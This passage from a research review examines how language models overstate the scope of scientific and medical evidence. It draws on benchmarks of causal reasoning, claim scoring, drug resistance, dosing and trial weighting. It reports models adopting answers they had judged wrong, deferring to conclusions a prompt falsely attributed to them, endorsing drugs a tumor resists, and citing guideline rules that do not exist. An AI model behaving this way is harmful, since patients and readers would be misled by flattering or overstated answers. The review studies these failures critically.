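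Participants as a whole rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generics for how broadly they applied, and hedged conclusions 0.30 points lower. The effect of tense was modest, and it was smaller for laypeople than for psychologists and biomedical researchers. Peters and colleagues conclude that the past tense may not reliably stop lay readers from overgeneralizing. This weakens the case for using tense to mark scope in summaries for the public, as well as Peters and Chin-Yee's earlier advice that developers make models summarize in the past tense.

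The groups also differed in how they rated generics. The figures below are differences from laypeople's ratings, in points on the five-point scale:

| Group | How broadly it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Both models rated generics as broader and more credible than laypeople did, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

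They also asked which wording would best report a significant finding of medium size. 64% of human participants chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek had rated generics as more broadly applicable than any other group did, yet it chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time, so a model's ratings do not reliably predict how it will write.

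High ratings are not always mistakes. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing other research, and many studies support a generic statement about statins. Participants saw each conclusion without its context, and the researchers did not ask how familiar they were with the topic. The researchers also did not separate what a sentence claims from what the reader believes, so someone could give "statins reduce the risk" a high rating because it sounds broad or because they believe it is true of most people. The human sample was Western, and 50 sets of answers from one chatbot show how consistent that chatbot is, not how language models in general respond.

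### Scoring claims against evidence

A measure that meets Grawitch's objection would compare a claim with the evidence for it, regardless of the abstract's wording. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) develop such a measure for machine-learning papers. They apply it to the papers' own abstracts and introductions, which they suspect oversell the results.

The study began with 872 papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. Eight language models voted on which sentences in each abstract and introduction stated the paper's own findings, which produced 10,641 claims. The models then voted on which passages, tables and figures in the rest of the paper supported each claim.

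Finally, each model scored every claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once using only the paper and again with each of the paper's peer reviews. The reviews raised the scores by only 0.028 on average but made the models agree more. For the test set, the reference score is the average of all these scores.

To check the automated scores, two evaluators with PhD-level training each rated 30 claims on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha between the human and automated scores was 0.62, which is reasonable agreement for a judgment of degree, but the sample was small.

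James and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the reference scores. Its concordance with them rose from 0.32 to 0.58 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.49 for the best larger models they tested without this training. This shows that a model can learn the panel's standards. Other models produced the reference scores, so evidence that those standards are right has to come from the human check.

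An example about embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent sentences inside a model, shows the difference from Peters and Chin-Yee's measure. James and colleagues wrote several versions of one paper's claim and scored them against the same evidence. In one version, the observations suggest that embeddings' movement toward the origin is one of several processes organizing the space. This version scored 0.1, which means the evidence supports it well. It is still generalized by Peters and Chin-Yee's definition because it describes a result in the present tense. A summary containing it would count as an error if the source had used the past tense.

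Another version begins "We formally prove" and says that a training method makes embeddings converge at the origin. It scored 0.85 because the paper contains experiments but no proof. The tense measure would classify it the same way as the cautious version. If it were rewritten in the past tense, the measure would classify it as restricted, even though it would still claim a proof that doesn't exist.

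RIGOURATE is therefore better at identifying claims that go beyond a paper's evidence. But its single score combines different faults, such as claiming proof and exaggerating the range of conditions. A score near 0 also doesn't show that the result holds in a population the paper didn't study.

### Why models broaden findings

In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters and Chin-Yee suggest two ways models may learn to generalize: from the texts in their training data, or from people who prefer answers that sound helpful and widely applicable.

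Human scientists' writing gives language models examples of overgeneralization to learn from. Peters, Krauss and Braganza, in *Generalization bias in science*, argue that researchers often generalize automatically, without noticing that the evidence is insufficient. In AI research, *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts about AI evaluations generalize from a finding about a particular model to AI as a whole.

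But the existence of such texts doesn't show that they cause models to broaden a summary. The models often added a generalization when the abstract they were summarizing had none, and the expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* did not differ significantly from their sources. This explanation also has trouble accounting for the gap between Claude 2 at 19% and LLaMA 3.3 70B at 89%, because the models' training data probably overlap heavily.

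Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they already believe. They found no meaningful correlation between a model's stated belief in a finding and how the model changed the certainty expressed. Models may instead have learned the conventions of particular genres. When asked for a news story, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model used phrases like "Scientists have discovered". Genre conventions can't fully explain the changes, though, because certainty also changed in plain paraphrases.

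The evidence about human preferences is somewhat more direct. Belem and colleagues cite research on question answering, not summarization, in which models came to prefer expressions of certainty after reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also found that human preference data penalized expressions of uncertainty. Peters and Chin-Yee add that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview release, broadened fewer findings than most of the other new models. This is weak support, because the preview model had also been fine-tuned and differed from the others in many ways.

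A stronger test would give the same abstracts to one model before and after its preference training. None of these studies did this, so it remains unclear whether changing that stage of training would solve the problem.

If training texts do contribute, the problem could reinforce itself. *SciZoom* (2026) compares machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The timing is consistent with researchers' writing tools removing hedges but doesn't prove that they are, and the pattern may not hold in other fields. Whatever the cause, future models will learn from these abstracts.

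## How language models answer causal questions about new populations

A model that restates a study's scope accurately may still misjudge whether the result applies to people outside the study. No benchmark appears to test that judgment directly, so the evidence comes from tests of related skills, such as comparing effects in two groups, identifying who responds differently, and recalling facts about a population.

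### The external-validity questions in CausalPitfalls

CausalPitfalls, the benchmark by Du and colleagues, covers 15 challenges, four of which concern external validity, and has five questions for each challenge. The researchers simulated a dataset of more than 500 records for each question and tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 in two ways. With direct prompting, the model read the raw data and answered without running code. With code, it received ten rows, wrote a program to analyze the whole dataset, and then interpreted the output.

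On external validity, scores ranged from 4% to 44% with direct prompting and from 9% to 51% with code. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored highest in both settings. The low scores with direct prompting are weak evidence of poor reasoning, because few statisticians could estimate regression coefficients as the models had to, by reading hundreds of rows and using at most 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words). The scores with code are a fairer measure of reasoning, but only for models that can write working programs. Mistral-7b, a weak model, averaged 8% across the whole benchmark with code, and 18% once it could correct programs that failed.

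In Du and colleagues' detailed results for direct prompting, external validity was the worst of the six categories for only three of the ten models, all of them weak. The other seven did worst on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if some past event had been different. For example, o4-mini scored 19% on counterfactuals and 44% on external validity, its third-best category. Mediation, which concerns effects that pass through an intermediate variable, was the best or second-best category for every model. These results contradict the paper's statement that all the models struggled most with external validity and mediation.

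The four external-validity challenges also gave quite different results:

| Challenge | Average of ten models, direct | Average with code | o4-mini, direct | o4-mini with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a school program's effect in two populations | 18% | 30% | 54% | 69% |
| Compare an effect in two time periods | 18% | 35% | 63% | 65% |
| Estimate how severity of illness changes a drug's effect | 11% | 36% | 32% | 51% |
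| Predict a drug's effect for a person of a given age | 20% | 21% | 29% | 18% |

Code raised the average score on the first three challenges, where much of the credit is for estimating and comparing effects. It made almost no difference on the last challenge, which is the closest to a question of scope, perhaps because running a regression doesn't show that frailty matters or what information is missing. The fall in o4-mini's score on that challenge could be chance, since it is based on only five questions.

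### Comparing two effects

The challenge about two populations supplies outcomes from both, so a model never has to transfer a result. It earns full credit for estimating the two effects, comparing them, and summarizing what they imply for transferability. But comparing average effects can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose large trials of the invented drug found a benefit of 8.4 points in one population and 4.4 in the other. The age-specific effects are the same in both, so the first trial's result carries over after reweighting by age. A model could instead report both figures, note that they differ, and conclude that the result doesn't transfer. That answer would meet most, and perhaps all, of the rubric's requirements. Equal averages wouldn't prove that the result transfers either, because a difference in age mix could hide a difference in how older people respond.

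Models may also mistake chance variation for meaningful differences. Du and colleagues gave several models real data on research grants in the Netherlands, where men had the higher success rate in some disciplines and women in others. The variation between disciplines was no larger than chance would produce. Every model still attributed the gaps to gender bias or raised Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data reverses within subgroups. A model that makes this mistake would probably also report effect modifiers that don't exist.

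### When the question doesn't say what to look for

Removing the hints from the questions lowered scores. Across all 15 challenges, o4-mini's average with direct prompting fell from 61% on the easiest versions to 18% on the hardest. With code, it fell from 57% to 33%.

Some of this drop may be due to the grading. For instance, the easiest version of one question includes a request for confidence intervals and a recommendation, and the hardest does not. Many of the rubrics give credit for reporting uncertainty, so a model can lose points for omitting something it wasn't asked for. Still, the hardest versions are closest to ordinary use, because someone who asks whether a drug would work in their town seldom mentions which effect modifier to check.

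Newer models show a similar gap between answering a well-specified question and working out what to investigate. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) let language models experiment on simulated systems with hidden causal models. In one part of the benchmark, each question specifies the decision to be made, such as choosing an action that improves the outcome in every subgroup. One of the 12 questions in this part was faulty, and no answer to it could count as correct. Several models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, got all of the other 11 right in at least one of the test's configurations.

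In the other part, the model receives a description of a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward. It has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. The system has about 25 controls with realistic names but randomly assigned roles, so background knowledge helps little. Chen and colleagues simulate the recommended repair and count it as a success if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

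Three of the nine kinds of hidden problem correspond to dimensions of scope. These are the shares of systems that the three leading models repaired:

| What the model has to discover | Dimension | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | Outcome | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| The benefit peaks at a middle dose | Dose | 37% | 72% | 61% |
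| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | Population | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The figures for Opus 5.5 come from 60 systems of each kind. The two GPT models were each tested on only six systems of each kind, with three attempts per system, so 6% is one success in 18 attempts.

The last row may understate how well the models find subgroups, because those systems also had a second, independent fault and a successful repair had to fix both. On systems with two independent faults and no subgroup problem, the same three models succeeded in 2%, 6% and 0% of attempts. Opus 5.5 found the exact subgroup policy in three of 60 attempts, but left out the other repair each time. That is still a low rate, so it seems hard for the models to recognize that a treatment suits only some people when nothing in the question suggests it.

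Some of the failures come from record-keeping. In the standard test, a model sees only its latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history, the share of systems that it both repaired and explained correctly rose from 41% to 56%.

ACED has no second population, because the models experiment on the same system they have to repair. The dose problems are also easier than the earlier question about 40 mg, since a model can try another dose. The benchmark therefore tests how well models discover an effect modifier or the best dose, but not what they would conclude about a place where they can't experiment.

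### Whom an estimate describes

Applying a result to new people requires knowing whom the original estimate describes. CausalReasoningBenchmark, by Sawarni and colleagues, tests part of this skill with real datasets. One of its questions is whether voting in a 2007 election made people more likely to vote again in 2008. The data come from an experiment that mailed encouragement to randomly chosen households. They can show only a local average treatment effect, which here is the effect of voting on people who voted because of the mailing. They provide no estimate for people who would have voted anyway or who stayed home despite the mailing.

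GPT-5.3, the model that Sawarni and colleagues tested, named the right kind of effect in 75% of the 174 questions. Its failure to do so in the other 25% is one reason why only 38% of its designs were fully correct.

Many of the errors involved regression discontinuity, a design that compares cases just above and below a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost an election. The resulting estimate describes cases at the cutoff. In 28 of 44 questions involving this design, GPT-5.3 called the estimate a local average treatment effect, which the benchmark counts as wrong. This may be mostly a difference in terminology, because economists often use that name for the effect at a cutoff also. If those 28 answers contained no other errors and the benchmark accepted them, the share of fully correct designs would rise from 38% to 54%.

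Whether a model chooses the right label is only weak evidence of whether it knows which populations an estimate applies to. It could choose the right label and still apply an estimate from narrow winners to candidates who won by a landslide. The benchmark doesn't test for this mistake, because every question is about the study's own data.

Its results on control variables are more informative about transport, which also depends on choosing the right variables to adjust for. GPT-5.3 left out necessary controls in 42 questions and included harmful ones in 10. But 24 of the 42 omissions repeated the same mistake. In one group of textbook questions about home visits to young children, the model wrongly assumed that the treatment had been randomized and so adjusted for nothing.

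### Getting the number right

Even with the right design, a model can calculate the wrong effect, and a transport formula will then carry the error to the new population. In *CAUSALVERIFY*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write analysis programs for 100 synthetic scenarios and compared each result with a reference estimate from the same data. Of the 426 programs that ran without an error, 66 (15.5%) failed the check. Forty of these gave a wrong estimate, and the researchers' software could not identify an estimate from the other 26.

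The standard was lenient, because any estimate within 50% of the reference passed. A model would pass if it answered 10 points for the town of Brin when the correct answer was 14. It would also pass if it reweighted the invented drug's trial by language and reported 6.15 points instead of 4.4. Both answers get the scope question wrong. With a 10% tolerance, 27% of working programs failed. A test of transport would need a tolerance at least that strict, because the adjusted and unadjusted answers are often close.

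In a second experiment, nine models read the background of a real paper and committed to a research design before seeing any data. They then applied the design to synthetic data that resembled the paper's. The models recovered both the reference estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of runs. When they were given the reference design and its technical conventions to use instead of their own, they did so in 51.5%. Some of the design errors concerned scope in a narrow sense, such as misreading which effect the paper estimated or breaking a stated rule about who belonged in the sample.

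The size of the improvement is uncertain. Agents based on Claude built the reference designs, and the two Claude models in the test did best with them. Excluding those two models, recovery rose from 9% to 39%. Zhang and colleagues later added six papers, for which recovery rose from 6% to 24%. For the last two, the only ones with every convention fixed in advance, all of the improvement came from the Claude models.

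The benchmark leaves out analyses of how effects vary between people. Zhang and colleagues also state that it does not test which scientific claims a setting justifies. A model could therefore get a perfect score without evaluating whether a result applies elsewhere.

### Facts about the target population

A transport formula also needs facts about the target population, such as its age mix. A user who asks whether a result applies to a particular country may not provide those facts, so the model may fill them in from memory.

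A wrong guess about the share of people under 65 can change the answer considerably. If that share is p, the average effect of the invented drug is 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p. The health service's share is 30%, which gives 4.4 points. A model that guessed 50% would get 6 points, even with the correct formula.

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested how well models know such facts. They built 169 tasks from ten sources of US national statistics on subjects such as health, income, education and crime. A typical task covers the share of people at each age who have ever used marijuana. The researchers asked the model whether a person aged 16, for example, had ever used it, and compared the model's probability of answering "yes" with the survey's figure.

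A score of 100 meant the model's answers were statistically indistinguishable from the survey, and 0 meant they were no better than an uninformed guess. The best average score was 22 for tasks involving one characteristic, such as age, and 17 for tasks involving two to five, such as age, race and income together.

Yes-or-no questions may understate what the models have learned. If most 16-year-olds have never used marijuana, a model could reasonably answer "no" every time. When Plečko and colleagues asked for probabilities instead, the best average score on the tasks with several characteristics rose from 17 to 33. But giving the true national average for every group would have scored 46, so models that had this average would have done better to ignore the differences between groups. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the smaller models on a subset of 63 tasks, but they didn't beat the national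 average either.

Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access to look up the figures for 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again. These tasks involved combinations such as marijuana use by education and race, which are harder to find in published tables. The models had done relatively well on three sources whose detailed tables are online. Fine-tuning two small models on invented stories about people in one of the surveys also helped little.

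The tests did not include any 2026 models, which may well search more effectively. Letting a model supply the target population's figures from memory would be unwise for now, especially when a formula requires figures for a combination of characteristics, such as age and frailty.

Plečko and colleagues conclude more broadly that the models' causal knowledge must be limited too. They cite a theorem that causal assumptions can't determine the effects of interventions without the correct distribution of the observed data. This is a fair warning about answers from memory, but it matters less for transport, because the causal effects come from the trial and the user can supply the missing figures.

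### Judging evidence and using it

A model may also judge correctly that a figure is wrong for the purpose and then use it anyway. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied this in more than ten million trials on twelve models. In one example, a model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, but a calculator tool reports 137. They tested separately whether models could recognize a supplied answer as wrong and whether they would use it when solving the problem.

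Models often had one of these abilities without the other. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when they encountered it while solving the problem. On some science problems, the rate reached 99.4%. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* reports a similar gap in models that overstated matches between papers.

Kawada and Kellis describe how a supplied answer changes a model's preference between that answer and an alternative:

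log(final odds) = w × log(initial odds) + influence of the supplied answer

A reasoner who followed the rules of probability would give the initial preference its full weight (w = 1). On the arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. With w = 0.4, a model that initially favored the correct answer by 9 to 1 would favor it by only about 2.4 to 1, before counting any influence from the supplied answer.

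The experiments also partly explain why a model can fail to use a correct judgment. In a Llama model, Kawada and Kellis could read the model's verdict on a supplied answer from its internal activity, but altering that signal barely affected the final answer. The corresponding change in a Gemma model did affect the final answer, so the failure is not the same in every model.

None of these problems involved study populations, settings or doses, so they are only indirect evidence about how models reason about scope. If models make the same error there, one could explain that the drug's trial enrolled too many young people and then still tell the health service to expect 8.4 points. This error might be harder to avoid than the one with the faulty calculator, because 8.4 points is a correct result for the people in the trial, while the calculator's 137 is false.

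## Applying medical evidence to a particular patient

A health service needs an average over its whole population, but a doctor usually has to decide about one person. Suppose a 72-year-old patient asks about the invented drug. The average benefit was 8.4 points in the trial and would be 4.4 across the health service's population, but the most relevant figure is the average for older people, which is 2 points. This patient's own response may still differ from that average.

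The patient may also differ from the trial's older participants. Weak kidneys may clear the drug slowly, so that an ordinary dose acts like a larger one. Another illness or a genetic mutation may change the response, or the patient may tolerate only half the dose. A doctor who looked for participants with all these characteristics would find few or none. If one in ten of the trial's 200 older participants had kidney disease, that would be 20 people, and only about ten of them would have received the drug. For most patients, doctors therefore have to combine trial results with guidelines and knowledge of how the drug works.

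### Eligibility and relevance

A trial's entry criteria show whom the researchers were willing to enroll. The researchers may have excluded some people for safety or because they would be hard to follow up. The trial has no data on those people, but that isn't evidence that the treatment fails in them. The missing data matter only if the reason they were excluded also changes the treatment's effect.

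*Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that KDIGO 2024, an international kidney guideline, supports the drug finerenone in a broader group of patients than the trial FIDELIO-DKD was designed to enroll. The guideline supports the drug for patients with at least 30 mg of the protein albumin per gram of creatinine in their urine, but the trial admitted patients with between 30 and 300 mg only if they also had diabetic eye disease. A patient with 100 mg and no eye disease would have been ineligible for the trial but may still be a good candidate for the drug. Similarly, two trials of another class of kidney-protecting drugs, RAS inhibitors, excluded patients on dialysis. Researchers running small separate trials later reported that these drugs slowed the loss of remaining kidney function in some dialysis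 patients.

An eligible patient may also get no benefit from a treatment. Imatinib treats certain leukemias, but it doesn't work against cancers with the ABL1 T315I mutation, as Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) note in *From Mutation to Medication*. A patient with that mutation could still meet every entry criterion of a trial that didn't test for it.

### Knowing a guideline and using it

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,536 items at three levels of difficulty. The easiest level has 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines. The next has 852 short cases that state the clinical question and supply the facts needed to answer it. The hardest has 365 real laboratory reports, which include irrelevant results and don't state the problem.

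Physicians wrote the scoring criteria and linked each medical claim to a passage in a guideline or similar source. They also checked that the source applied to the patient's age, illnesses and type of test. A model's score is the share of available points it earns, but any critical safety error reduces an item's score to zero.

The models scored 97.5% to 99.7% on the guideline questions, 29% to 66% on the short cases, and 18% to 45% on the laboratory reports. For the reports, the researchers also scored six stages of reasoning. In a case of fatty liver disease, for example, a model must identify the relevant results, calculate a score for liver scarring, find the rule for interpreting it, apply the rule to the patient, and suggest what to do next.

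| Stage | Average score of ten models | Agreement among physicians (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant information | 77.0% | 0.75 |
| Calculating clinical scores | 39.2% | 0.92 |
| Matching the case to evidence | 16.5% | 0.74 |
| Applying the evidence | 36.6% | 0.62 |
| Recommending next steps | 16.0% | 0.62 |
| Avoiding critical errors | 95.5% | 0.86 |

The 16.5% score for matching evidence is misleadingly low, because models had to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, when the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. Every model scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, so models sometimes reached the right conclusion without citing the rule behind it. The prompt may also have lowered the scores for recommendations, since interpreting a report doesn't necessarily include proposing treatment.

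The 36.6% for applying evidence is closer to a measure of scope, but it is also less certain. Three physicians judged one model's answers, and agreement between each physician and the other two was lower for applying evidence than for any other stage, with kappas from 0.48 to 0.69. They disagreed this much even though they only had to decide whether an answer met a written criterion, not how to treat a patient.

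The drop between levels also partly reflects how the questions are asked, because the first level is multiple choice and names the guideline to recall. No physicians took the test, so there is no human score for comparison. Still, the results show that a near-perfect score on guideline questions is weak evidence of how well a model will handle a patient's records.

### Drugs that a tumor resists

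Ashrafi and Daneshjou studied a narrower failure, in which a model recommends a cancer drug even though the tumor has a mutation that makes it resistant to that drug. They based their questions on 1,464 cases of resistance from five expert-curated databases. Each question named the cancer, the mutation and a proposed drug, and the model could strongly recommend the drug, consider it, call the evidence insufficient or advise against it. They counted either of the first two answers as an endorsement.

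In cases from the main database, CIViC, nine models endorsed between 21.8% and 81.4% of the drugs that the tumors resisted. These rates mean little alone, because a model that endorses nearly everything will score badly without having misread any mutation in particular. The researchers therefore also asked about tumors that were sensitive to the proposed drug, and compared cases with the same gene and strength of evidence. Results for five of the models were:

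| Model | Endorsed when tumor was resistant | Endorsed when tumor was sensitive | Matched difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.7% | 70.1% | 39.7 points |
| o4-mini | 21.8% | 61.7% | 29.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 79.9% | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4% | 86.8% | 5.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4% | 82.3% | −2.1 points |

Qwen showed no measurable ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. The researchers chose this matched measure after seeing the weak results of their preregistered test, so they call it exploratory.

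The failure rate also depends heavily on the database. Claude Opus 5 endorsed the drug in 23.7% of the resistance cases in CIViC but 6.2% of those in another database, and o4-mini's rate fell from 21.8% to 1.8%. A third database, OncoKB, included assessments for 175 of CIViC's 312 resistance cases and confirmed resistance in only 41. Four models endorsed the drug in at most 2.4% of those 41 cases, so some of the apparent failures may reflect weak or disputed evidence of resistance. But that doesn't explain every failure, since Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly recommended the drug in 39% of the confirmed cases.

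The databases can also lose the scope of a finding. A simple extraction would list the drug olaparib as unsuitable for cancers with a BRCA1 mutation, which are the cancers it treats. The original entry is about *secondary* mutations in BRCA1, which may cause resistance. Ashrafi and Daneshjou removed such conditional entries so that a model wouldn't lose points for a correct recommendation.

The researchers' first explanation for the failures was that models had learned about the resistance but didn't use that information. When asked directly, seven models identified the resistance in 63.5% to 88.5% of CIViC cases. GPT-4o still endorsed the drug in 60.5% of the cases where it had identified the resistance. When the researchers quoted each model's correct answer back to it, endorsement in those cases fell to between 0% and 3.5%, so a reminder seemed to be enough.

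Further experiments undermined this explanation. When the researchers told each model that it had reached the opposite conclusion, endorsement rose for all seven models, though the increase for Claude Opus 5 could have been chance. GPT-4o's rate rose to 95.2%. Telling the models to consider the evidence, without attributing a conclusion to them, changed endorsement by less than one point on average. The models were apparently following whatever conclusion the prompt attributed to them, so the fall in endorsement after a correct reminder doesn't show that they were using their own knowledge.

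Endorsement fell to between 6.1% and 23.1% when the models received the database's actual statement about resistance, and most of the remaining endorsements were only "consider". For four of the seven models, this statement reduced endorsement far more than one about drug sensitivity in the same gene, so its content mattered. But the statement nearly stated the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could find the right evidence itself.

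### Doses and kidney function

No test appears to isolate a model's ability to adapt a dose limit to a patient's kidney function or age. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) introduces the closest one, MedPIC-Bench. It uses matched pairs of questions, like those about the town of Brin, that differ in the patient details that determine whether a medication rule applies.

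One rule is to reduce the dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL per minute. In one example, a model recommended a lower dose for a patient whose kidney function was too good for the rule to apply. Errors were most pronounced in cases like this, where the patient's details made a familiar warning inapplicable. Models specialized for medicine were not consistently better. This is the right design for testing whether models recognize a rule's scope, but the benchmark covers medication safety in general, not only dosing.

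*Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tests whether models approve over-the-counter drug doses that break the dosing rules, and whether they give a definite answer when the question lacks necessary facts. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* gives chatbots a patient's kidney function and asks whether any dose needs adjusting, so it doesn't test whether they would check this without being asked.

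In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses in three difficult cases: an adult with acute kidney injury, and an 11-year-old and a 2-year-old on continuous dialysis. The recommendations agreed with the researchers' reading of the literature 63% of the time on average, ranging from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. When one person repeated a question, the recommended daily dose sometimes varied by as much as 1,000%.

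For the toddler, Claude once recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day. The literature supported 80 to 120 mg per kilogram a day, or 800 to 1,200 mg for a 10 kg child. The answer included equations, which could make it look more reliable than it was. Claude acknowledged uncertainty in every case, but its answers matched the literature only 69% of the time.

Measured agreement also depends on the reference used. Claude's agreement with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use, was only 28%. The study covered three cases and used chatbots from mid-2025, so it is a reason for caution about those products but not an estimate of what current models can do. Its results also can't show whether an error came from misjudging the scope of the evidence or from a mistake in arithmetic.

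Yeh and colleagues examined another kind of kidney limit, which determines whether to start a drug at all. They gave four models 100 invented cases and asked which kidney-protecting drugs were missing. For two classes of drug, the prompt stated the thresholds, and the models found 97% to 100% of the omissions. For RAS inhibitors, the cases included 20 patients with a kidney filtration rate below 15, where the guideline makes no recommendation about starting treatment. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the drug in 85% of these cases, GPT-5.4 in 55%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1 in 10% each.

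Nobody has established the correct answer, so these rates are not error rates. GPT-5.4 recommended the drug for all 11 patients who were not on dialysis and none of the nine who were, which is a defensible policy. The models gave a reason every time they withheld the drug, but some reasons were false. For example, DeepSeek R1 twice said that the guideline recommends against these drugs for patients on dialysis, but the guideline contains no such recommendation.

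### Weighting trials by their entry criteria

When several trials exist, a doctor might give more weight to those whose participants resemble the patient. *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis* (Zhao, Zhang and Xu, 2026) automates a version of this idea in a system called EligMeta. The user chooses a target trial to represent the patients of interest. A language model reads the entry criteria of all the trials and writes rules that penalize differences from the target, each with a severity from 0 to 1. A program then applies the rules and adds up each trial's penalties.

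The program converts a trial's total penalty, p, into a weight in three steps, where P is the largest penalty of any trial:

f = (e^(−γp) − e^(−γP)) / (1 − e^(−γP))

score = B + (100 − B) × f

weight = score / sum of all scores

The user chooses γ, which controls how quickly the weight falls as the penalty rises, and B, which gives even the least similar trial some influence. The system multiplies these weights by the usual ones, which depend on each trial's size and number of events. Unlike the earlier methods that reweight individual participants, it needs only published results and entry criteria.

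The example concerns vomiting in patients who take olaparib. The target is a trial in pancreatic cancer, and the other three trials enrolled women with ovarian or related cancers. In a conventional analysis, olaparib multiplies the risk of vomiting by 2.18. EligMeta gives the pancreatic trial more weight, which lowers the estimate to 1.97. The result depends on the settings. The stated value of B is 20, which would have given about 1.92, but the published weights match B = 25.

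The published 95% interval also narrows, from 1.71–2.79 to 1.76–2.20. This is implausible because the new estimate relies more heavily on the smallest trial. Applying the standard variance formula for a pooled risk ratio with EligMeta's weights gives an interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.6.

Zhao, Zhang and Xu's proof doesn't justify favoring similar trials. It shows that their estimate is approximately unbiased in large samples if every trial has the same true risk ratio, but in that case the conventional estimate is unbiased too. If the true ratios differ, the weighted average mixes them and may not equal the ratio in the target population. The pancreatic trial's own estimate was 1.32, with a wide interval from 0.63 to 2.74. Moving from 1.32 to 1.97 makes sense only if the ovarian trials are informative about pancreatic patients. The weighting relies on that assumption but provides no evidence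 for it.

Similar entry criteria also don't guarantee similar participants. Two trials of the invented drug could both admit all adults, yet 80% of participants might be under 65 in one trial and 30% in the other. EligMeta would not penalize this difference, although the average effects would be 8.4 and 4.4 points. It could also penalize a difference in entry criteria that doesn't change the effect.

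The method does make its judgments easy to inspect. In the olaparib example, one rule adds 0.9 for trials that required several rounds of platinum chemotherapy. The published totals are possible only if the program applied this rule to a trial of newly diagnosed patients who had completed their first round, and failed to apply it to a trial that required at least two. A reader can find this mistake by adding up the penalties, which would be much harder if a model had reported only a similarity score. The weighting is therefore reasonable as a sensitivity analysis, or as a way to list differences for a doctor to consider. To apply the result to a patient, the doctor still needs a reason to think the remaining differences don't change the drug's effect.

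## Training models to respect the limits of evidence

Asking models to be accurate didn't stop them from broadening findings in their summaries, so developers may have to change the models themselves, for example by training them on generated questions like those about the town of Brin. Nobody appears to have published such an attempt, but several groups have trained models on other causal questions.

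### Two ways to learn from one question

In one version of the Brin question, strain A really is more common there. The drug helps only patients with strain A, so the correct answer is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 14 points.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a worked solution, such as "The towns differ in their mix of strains, the strain changes the drug's effect, and reweighting gives 14." Training makes each word of this solution more probable, given the question and the words before it. Training treats every word alike, so the model may learn the solution's phrasing without learning when to reweight.

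In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the developer supplies only the correct answer, 14. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which three end in 14, four end in 10 and one is a refusal. A program scores each correct answer 1 and the others 0, so the average score is 0.375. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each score with that average. Training then makes the correct answers more likely, because they score above the average, and the others less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

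Either method can teach a shortcut, such as always reweighting, unless the training set also includes the version in which Brin's test is faulty. Even then, a correct answer is weak evidence of good reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding final answers alone doesn't ensure that a model's written reasoning can be verified or affects the answer.

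### CauGym

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,500 questions from their CauGym dataset. The questions cover seven tasks. Two concern the average effect of a treatment, either on everyone or on a group that received it. Three involve distinguishing direct effects from indirect ones, and two concern the probability that a treatment was necessary or sufficient for an outcome. Each task concerns a single population, so none involves transporting a result from one population to another.

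The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a small number of worked solutions, a step they call a cold start. They then compared five ways of continuing:

| Training | What the model learns from | CaLM benchmark | Questions with facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.2% | not reported |
| Cold start only | A few worked solutions | 51.0% | 51.9% |
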